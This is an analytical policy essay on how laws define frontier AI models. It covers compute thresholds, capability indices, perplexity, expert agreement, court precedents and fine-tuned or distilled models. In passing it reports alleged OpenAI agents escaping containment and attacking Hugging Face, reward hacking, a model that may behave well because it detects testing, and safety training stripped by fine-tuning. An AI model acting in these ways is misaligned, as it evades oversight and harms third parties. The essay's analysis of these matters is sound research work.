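That is about a hundredth of the estimate for Grok-3. The comparison somewhat understates how much computing Alibaba's Qwen model needs, because the formula leaves out later training and the model reasons at length before it answers. Even if later training doubled the total, it would still be just under 10^25.

Anthropic provided better evidence on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used considerably fewer operations.

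In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply left out the later stages. A commenter pointed out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but it would owe no transparency report for a new Claude model below the threshold, however capable.

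McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside regulation. This was presumably the July 2026 attack over which California has sued OpenAI. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked the site for more than two days, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

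Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them more than their competitors.

The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects the gap to grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. The developer would still need enormous computing power to run experiments and produce training data, so a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would still cover it.

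### Computing after training

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into generating training data with other models. They also let models reason for longer before answering. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that governments were writing laws around pre-training just as companies were turning to other methods.

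Public figures on computing at the time of use are scarce, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, each answer takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^4 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP

A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would use 10^26 operations in 125 days. None of these operations count under SB 53, because its definition covers only training.

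Adding the computing used to run a model to the total would not fix the problem, because the total would then mostly measure popularity. A homework helper with many users would have a higher total than a hacking tool with few. Computing per answer is closer to what matters, but users often choose how much to pay for and can split one large job into many small ones, so a developer could not work out in advance whether its model would be covered.

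### The supercomputer precedent

American officials have had this trouble before with computer exports. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to certain countries, partly because the buyers might use them to design nuclear weapons. The rules measured speed by "composite theoretical performance", which officials calculated from the processors' specifications and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

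In 1995 the Clinton administration divided the world into four groups of countries. The third included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, and selling them a computer above these limits required a licence:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
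| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about once a year. Officials kept raising it because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

Congress slowed the updates. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and a change to that figure had to wait 180 days while Congress reviewed it. If computers double in speed every year, they get about 40% faster in that time.

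The measure itself also failed, because buyers could link many cheap machines, each below the limit, to get the performance of a supercomputer. In December 2000 Congress's auditors reported that the system was ineffective, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another measure of peak speed.

Raising the limit meant exporters no longer needed licenses for office computers, but a 2,000-MTOPS machine was still just as useful for designing a bomb. Officials had given up on controlling machines of that speed because anyone could buy them. A government that raises a compute threshold for AI could make the same concession without saying so.

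### Lines drawn in test scores

A law could set a minimum test score instead of measuring inputs, but any single test soon stops distinguishing the top models. Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. A law with a threshold of 86% would have picked out GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 it could not have separated the leading models from those just behind them.

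The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide, explains that it borrows item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, on the same scale. In its simplest form the theory assumes

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get half of the test right, and one whose ability is two units higher should get about 88% right. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from whatever results they have, so no model needs to take every test, and they can add harder tests once models score near the top on the old ones. Epoch then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

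A fixed threshold on this index would still cover more and more models over time. According to Epoch's table, a law with a threshold of 145 would have covered its first model, OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and 15 models by the end of that year. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. As with any fixed threshold, covering more models over time is a flaw only if the law is meant to cover just the leading ones.

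The line would also separate models whose scores are too close to tell apart reliably. The law would cover Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores 145.05, but not OpenAI's o4-mini, which scores 144.92, although Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two span four or five points and mostly overlap.

Scores can also change without any change in the model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. Anthropic's version gives o3 a score of 149 and Epoch's table gives it 146.8, so a law with a threshold of 148 would have to specify which version of the index it meant and from what date.

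Even a good index needs tests that are hard for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and doesn't depend on setting exams.

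Take a text of four tokens. Before seeing each one, a model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that might come next. Suppose it gives the four that actually appear probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is the average of their natural logarithms with the minus signs removed, and perplexity is e raised to that power:

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223 + 2.303) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.151

perplexity = e^1.151 ≈ 3.16

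The model's uncertainty was about the same as if each token were a choice among 3.16 equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured this on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects another jump in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0.

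Pachocki wants developers to agree on perplexity limits and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. The proposal is meant to pace development, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models it covers. Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting many abilities at once. Both better methods and more compute lower it, so a threshold can cover a capable model even if it was trained with little compute. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins.

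### Anthropic's figures and objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's article and replied with Anthropic's own losses. They fall from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.225. Each company tests its models on its own code, so Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, even though they look far better.

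Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. One objection is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the capabilities index disagree badly about four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
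| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four. Loss also fails to distinguish three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. All three have a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

A second objection is that developers could easily raise the loss. They could change how training winds down or have the model learn a slightly different task, and still end up with an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising it wouldn't hurt the company. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

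Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training exercises with rewards, and a flaw in one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task.

The evidence for this comes from comparing four Claude models that went through the same later training. In automated audits, their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits this is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason.

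The first two objections matter more for a coverage test than the third, which concerns a limit on training. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, because a law that used loss alone would have the same flaw as existing laws based on pre-training compute.

Other critics doubt the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that models that split text into tokens differently get different scores. OpenAI also admits that its test contains only a small amount of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact. A regulator could address some of these problems by keeping its own secret collection of recent text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. The regulator would need access to each model before reinforcement learning,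 which companies have never had to give an outsider.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results. This approach would track the danger much better than any single number, but it would lose the advantage of knowing early, and with certainty, whether the law covers a model.

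### Who can move the line

If legislators keep a number, someone has to update it. The three main texts differ on who does this and whether they can raise the number, lower it, or both.

| Text | Who changes the number | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's legislature, after advice from the state's technology department | Up or down | Advice every year, first due by 1 January 2027 |
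| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When technical progress makes it necessary |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | A review at least every two years, then a wait of at least 180 days |

California's first recommendations had not appeared by August 2026, when the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments at the end of May. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models were below the threshold, probably the most useful fact anyone could have submitted. The department can still consider it because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

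The department must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted 10^26, the department would need a good reason to recommend anything else. The advice has no legal effect until the legislature passes a bill. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would normally change the law in 2028 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, the new threshold would already be twice as high as it should be when it took effect.

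The European Commission can move faster by using a delegated act, although the European Parliament and the member states get a few months to object. So far it has chosen not to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to cross a threshold that reflected the technology of 2023. The Commission has to weigh keeping up with the market against giving companies rules they can plan around.

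Critics in Europe mainly complain that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many models, while Anthropic wants American law to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because the higher figure covers too few. Both can be right, because a threshold of 10^25 will cover plenty of mediocre models, like the fictional Heron, and one of 10^26 will miss some of the best in the world. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and officials would have to designate them one by one.

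The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these complaints. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary can only "increase" the thresholds, which helps when cheaper hardware lets harmless models cross them. If better algorithms let dangerous models stay below a threshold, the Under Secretary can only publish a finding that no increase is warranted.

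As training becomes more efficient, companies can also build more capable models without being covered, even if the threshold in the statute stays the same. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2029 is as capable as a 2027 model trained with about 4 × 10^26. If the Under Secretary also doubled the threshold to 2 × 10^26 in the middle of 2029, uncovered models could be as capable as a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^27 operations at the start of 2027.

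Mistakes would also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold and a new training method then made small models dangerous, the department might argue that it could repeal its own regulation, but repeal would only return the threshold to 10^26. A careful official might therefore never raise it, and companies with harmless models would remain covered.

There is a case for preventing an agency from lowering the threshold. Doing so would impose duties on companies that had none, and the agency would be enlarging its own authority. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a statute takes effort to pass but has democratic legitimacy and better protection against legal challenges. A start-up that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations can also be sure that no regulator will lower the threshold below that figure partway through.

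Congress could protect the start-up in other ways. It could let the Under Secretary lower the line only for training runs that begin after the change, or only as far as 10^25. It could also schedule reductions in the statute, such as 10^26 in 2027, 5 × 10^25 in 2028 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029, and let the regulator halt them if progress slowed. Companies could then plan several years ahead, though the schedule would still depend on a guess about the pace of progress.

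Maldonado instead wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would track danger more closely than any schedule of compute thresholds, provided the office could find tests that new models did not make obsolete within a year.

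## Do the people who recognise frontier models agree, and who can overrule them?

If a federal office decided which models were dangerous enough to cover, the decision on a borderline model might depend on which officials reviewed it. Two companies with similar models could get opposite decisions, and at least one would want a way to challenge the result. Psychologists have measured how much people agree when they sort things into categories, though not with AI models. Courts have already reviewed disputed designations of insurers and social networks.

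### Canoes, crutches and kitchen utensils

For *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 Princeton students 540 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. In the list of kitchen utensils, only 2 or 3% of the answers about the most typical items went against the majority, compared with 47% for two less typical items.

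The students changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time between the two sessions, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*. Hampton reanalysed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that people were broadly more likely to say "yes" to more typical items. Some of the exceptions arose because people were unfamiliar with the item, which distorted their typicality ratings. Unfamiliarity could also distort officials' judgments of a model from a laboratory they barely know.

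Judges might do better than students because interpreting words is part of their job. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) showed 25 objects to 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public. Some people in each group said whether each object was a vehicle. Others decided whether it was an "ailac", an invented word. They used either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or examples of how news websites use the word, with "ailac" in its place. The invented word was meant to stop them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles.

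Judges, students and the public gave very similar answers. All the judges who relied on their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, and only 8% of them said the same of crutches. But each group split about evenly over a canoe, so legal training didn't produce agreement on the doubtful case.

The judges who used the definition were more generous, and 32% of them accepted crutches. Those who used the news examples were much stricter, and about four in five rejected an aeroplane. Each method had only about 30 judges, so these percentages are rough, but the larger groups showed the same pattern. Tobia estimates that someone who relied on either source alone would usually depart from most people's ordinary judgement on 20–35% of the objects.

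Tobia took the news examples from a method that two American legal writers had proposed for courts, and *The Corpus and the Critics* (Lee and Mouritsen, 2021) continues to defend it. Tobia doesn't present the error rate as an estimate of mistakes in actual cases, because a real judge would also know the word and could read the rest of the statute.

The experiment still suggests that the wording of a frontier law affects which models it covers. A broad phrase such as "highly capable general-purpose model" resembles the dictionary definition, so officials who apply it literally will probably cover too many models. A list of famous models followed by "and similar models" is closer to the news examples and will probably cover too few.

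Tanswell, Davies and colleagues studied Hart's "no vehicles in the park" rule in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*. They showed people two objects at a time and asked some to choose the better example of a vehicle, some the worse violation of the rule, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of "vehicle" and the purpose of the rule affected what people counted as a violation, so Hart and Fuller were each partly right about how people read rules.

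Researchers can use such choices to score and rank the objects without anyone defining "vehicle". A government could ask experts to compare AI models in the same way, and might get a reliable ranking even if the experts would never agree on a definition. It would then have to decide how far down the ranking the law should apply.

The way the question is asked matters too. When 200 volunteers judged rules such as "no shoes in the house", they called it a violation about 62% of the time if someone broke the rule's wording harmlessly, such as by trying on brand-new shoes. They called it a violation only about 22% of the time if someone did harm that the wording didn't cover, such as by walking in with muddy bare feet. In a later experiment with 364 people, this difference appeared only when the researchers also asked whether the person was to blame. Two offices could therefore classify the same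 model differently if only one office's form has a separate question about danger.

### An experiment nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested whether experts agree on which AI models are at the frontier. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by giving 20 experts the same evaluation results for 100 models, with the names removed, and asking them to sort the models twice, a month apart.

The raw level of agreement would flatter the experts, because most models are obviously nowhere near the frontier. If two experts each picked ten models at random, they would on average agree about

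0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

of the 100. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two experts each pick ten models and have only five in common. They still agree about 90 of the 100 models, but their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A law would cover a substantially different set of companies depending on which expert it relied on.

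Experts might well agree more about AI models than judges did about canoes. Everyone knows what a canoe is like, so people who disagree about it are disagreeing about what the word means. Experts who disagree about a model may have seen different test results, and more testing would bring them closer together. But more testing wouldn't help if one expert thought excellence at biology was enough and another wanted excellence at everything.

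A panel that votes can reduce random mistakes. If five officials each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But officials who read the same reports and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. And if the law hasn't settled what counts as a frontier model, there may be no right answer.

### An insurer that overturned its designation

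After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mainly of financial regulators. The council can designate a financial firm that isn't a bank if the firm's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm under stricter rules. The council must consider ten factors listed in the statute, such as the firm's debts and its links with other large firms, plus any other risk-related factors it thinks appropriate. Like the EU AI Act's criteria for designating models, the listed factors have no assigned weights.

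The council published guidance in 2012 on how it would use this power. It promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress as well as how far that distress could spread. It defined a threat to stability as a disruption severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy".

In July 2013 the council told MetLife, a large life insurer, that it was considering the company for designation. The council had already screened MetLife in two rounds without telling it. Over the next 14 months the council's staff met MetLife 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife. The dissenter, Roy Woodall, held the seat Congress had reserved for someone with insurance expertise.

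MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She did not decide whether MetLife was dangerous, because the statute allowed the court to review only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". That standard gives officials wide discretion but requires them to consider the important factors and admit when they change policy.

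The council had failed on both counts. Under its guidance, it used three categories, including a firm's debts and need for ready cash, to judge whether the firm was likely to get into trouble. When it designated MetLife, it considered only what would happen if the company was already in trouble. The council could have changed its approach and given reasons, but it insisted that its approach had not changed.

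The council also had not shown that the economy would suffer significant damage. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." The council pointed out, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and could lose money, but it never estimated how much they would lose. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral when it added up what others could lose.

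The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which the company estimated at billions of dollars. Collyer relied here on a Supreme Court case from the year before, in which the Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants.

MetLife had also argued that the statute didn't apply to it, because more than 30% of its assets were abroad and foreign insurance didn't count as financial activity. Collyer rejected this argument, so the company was still eligible for designation, and the council could in principle have started again with better reasons.

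The government appealed the ruling that removed MetLife's designation but settled in January 2018, according to the Wikipedia article *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2016) counted four companies that the council had designated, of which only MetLife sued. The other three have since lost the designation too, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has not designated a company in more than a decade.

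Its guidance has changed with the party in power. The first Trump administration made designation harder in 2019, and the Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to restore most of the 2019 version and emphasise regulating risky activities before individual firms. The proposal would also require a cost-benefit analysis before each designation, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. All of this happened under one statute, so a law that leaves frontier models to official judgement could cover a dozen developers under one president and none under the next.

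MetLife won largely because it could hold the council to its published guidance. The American framework for AI reviews is unpublished, so a developer assessed under it would have nothing comparable to cite. Because published guidance can be used to challenge their decisions, officials have a reason to publish as little as they can. A statute that relies on their judgement should therefore require them to publish guidance and explain any departure from it.

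The case was also very slow by the standards of AI. The council took 17 months from its notice to its decision, and the court took another 15 to rescind it. A developer that won after 32 months would probably have already retired the model. A second group of officials could provide a quicker check by assessing the model within a few weeks, without knowing what the first group had decided. That would also show how often officials disagree.

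### Companies that the numbers presume to be gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which began to apply in May 2023, places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose online services other businesses need to reach their customers. A company qualifies if it meets three general conditions, and the act presumes that each is met once the company passes certain numbers:

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
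|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | The user numbers above in each of the last three years |

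A company that reaches the numerical thresholds can try to rebut the presumptions, but its arguments must meet the same high standard as an AI developer's under the AI Act. If they do, the European Commission can open an investigation.

X, formerly Twitter, told the Commission in March 2024 that its social network met the numerical thresholds for a gatekeeper, but argued that the network was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers. The Commission opened an investigation in May and agreed with X in October. X had no gatekeeper duties while it waited, whereas a developer whose AI model exceeds the EU's compute threshold still has duties while it argues its case.

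ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued after the Commission designated it in September 2023, and lost. It argued that its enormous market value came mainly from its business in China and was therefore weak evidence of its impact in Europe. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google rather than an entrenched power, and that many TikTok users also used rival networks.

The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It reasoned that ByteDance's global value and TikTok's very large number of European users showed that ByteDance had the money and the potential to profit from those users. TikTok might have been a challenger in 2018, but it had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and it kept growing after its rivals launched competing short-video services. Young people also spent more time on it than on other networks. TikTok was an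 important gateway even if its users also used other networks. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

The Commission seems to have remained open to ByteDance's arguments. In May 2024 it accepted the company's argument that TikTok's advertising service was not an important gateway, although the service met the numerical thresholds. It has also designated a service that fell short of them. In April 2024, after an investigation, it designated Apple's operating system for the iPad, which had slightly too few users in the EU but 11 times the required number of business users.

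These cases are good evidence that officials sometimes uphold a numerical presumption and sometimes set it aside. They also show why ByteDance had a harder case than MetLife. The American council had to show that an insurer's distress could damage the economy, and it lost because it hadn't done the analysis to support that claim. The Commission could start from the numbers, and ByteDance then had to explain why they were misleading.

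But a platform's numbers are much more directly tied to the harm than an AI model's training compute is. Having 45 million users is part of what makes a platform hard for businesses to avoid. Using 10^25 operations to train a model doesn't in itself hurt anyone, so a developer with a harmless model may have a better argument than ByteDance did. The General Court also took eight months to rule under a fast-track procedure, which is quick for a court but longer than some models stay on the market.

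### How large is a small motor?

An official who designates a company usually applies a term that a legislature wrote. If the term is unclear, courts in the United States increasingly decide what it means. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this change with a dispute about small electric motors.

A federal energy statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The statute defined the term partly by reference to a 1987 industry standard, but the definition didn't settle how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that the term excluded motors above one horsepower.

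The appeals court that heard the case in 2011 applied *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have preferred another. The judges found the definition ambiguous and the department's range reasonable, so the department won.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference. A court today could still find that Congress had given the department the power to settle the question. Otherwise it would choose the better of the two readings, giving the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. The manufacturers would have a much better chance. Judges still give agencies some leeway on facts, so a regulator's finding that a model can break into a bank's computers is more likely to survive a challenge than its view of what "frontier model"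 means.

Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now play a "commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain the development of AI. According to the paper, this is probably somewhat overstated, because an agency can still define a term if Congress expressly gives it that power. The energy statute directed the department to set standards for small electric motors, but did not direct it to define them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, by contrast, directed the Department of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed" the technical conditions for its reporting duties. If Congress put those words in a statute, *Loper Bright* would probably not prevent the department from setting those conditions.

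Suppose Congress instead copied the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which compared models with those from 2024. A regulator might announce that by 2028 a model needed only 6 × 10^24 operations to match the 2024 models. If the statute didn't say that the regulator could set such a figure, a developer whose model was just above it could ask a court to ignore it, even if it was sensible.

### Too narrow and too broad

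Express grants of authority also have limits. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Court applied the doctrine there to reject a rule on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical statute that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department define them by "technical conditions". The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after someone invents a kind of AI that is just as capable with far less compute. Developers of the new systems could argue that Congress had never clearly approved licences for a new industry on such different grounds, and a court sceptical of regulation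 might agree.

Congress could respond by giving the department almost unlimited discretion, but that would raise a problem under the nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from handing over its power to legislate. Under the doctrine, a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Court declined to tighten the test in June 2025, when it upheld a programme that subsidises phone and internet services.

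A careful drafter would therefore say who defines the term, what the definition is for and what kinds of evidence it may use. For example:

> The Secretary shall define "frontier model" by regulation, and revise the definition at least once a year, to cover general-purpose models that could give substantial help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. The definition may use training compute, test results or any other evidence of capability.

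The instruction to define the term answers the objection the manufacturers could raise today about small motors. The reference to cyberattacks and biological weapons gives the Secretary a principle to follow. The last sentence makes it harder to argue that Congress meant only compute, although it can't rule out a major questions challenge.

The FRONTIER Act grants the Commerce Department a narrower power. The department may raise the compute threshold, but that doesn't clearly allow it to add a capability test for efficient models. To add one, it would have to argue that Congress had implicitly granted that power, and courts would no longer defer to its interpretation under *Chevron*.

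## Models that are fine-tuned, distilled or changed in steps

Developers can make an efficient model from a finished one, often one that another company has published, by training it further, shrinking it, or using its answers to teach a smaller model. These methods add very different amounts to a compute total, and several companies may share the work. Drafters therefore have to decide whose computation counts toward the total and who is responsible for the resulting model.

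### Five ways to make one model from another

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or polite conversations. It can take very little computing. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that it had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. Even an H100 at full speed would perform about 1.8 × 10^18 operations in that time. Training the model on about 15 trillion tokens had taken Meta about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, more than three million times as many. In earlier work on Llama 2, the group found that a model kept its general abilities after its safety training was removed.

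Further reinforcement learning usually takes more compute and can make a model much more capable. DeepSeek applied it to its V3 base model and raised the model's score on an American secondary-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. This took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the 2.7 million used for pre-training.

DeepSeek also tried distillation. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from its R1 model, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on them. The student scored 72.6% on the same competition, against 79.8% for R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the training took

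6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a two-thousandth of what Alibaba had spent on the Qwen model. One competition can't show that the student matched R1 at anything else, but it had clearly learned a lot of mathematics for very little.

Pruning means removing the parts of a model that contribute least, then training the rest for a while to recover lost performance. In 2024 Nvidia pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to make versions with eight billion and four billion parameters. These needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than models of the same size trained from scratch, and scored up to 16% higher on the MMLU exam.

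Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely and needs little or no training. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 200 gigabytes at four. Researchers at Neural Magic and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria ran more than 500,000 evaluations of quantised Llama 3.1 models. They found no loss of accuracy with one 8-bit format and a loss of 1–3% with another. The model's total training compute hardly changes, but more people can afford the hardware to run it.

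Distillation causes a different problem for a compute threshold than pruning and quantisation do, although Maldonado groups the three together. A fine-tuned, pruned or quantised model still contains its parent's weights in altered form, so a law can add the parent's training compute to the model's total. A distilled model need not contain any of its teacher's weights.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model in California?

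The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds later training to the original run. Suppose a laboratory called Marlow trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it. A software company called Dunmore then spends 2 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning it:

9.9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is a frontier model, but most of the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Dunmore used 2% of that amount. Marlow used more, but its own model never passed the threshold.

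On the most natural reading, then, nobody owes any duties for this frontier model. Dunmore does owe a duty if it has already trained a frontier model of its own, as a leading laboratory would have but a bank would not. It is then a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report before it releases this one.

*More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill passed, reached the similar conclusion that companies that customise somebody else's model have no obligations. A reader objected in the comments that the law counts the original training run, so a company that fine-tunes a model should have to count it too. The objection has some merit, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which include the original run. On that reading, Dunmore is a frontier developer after all.

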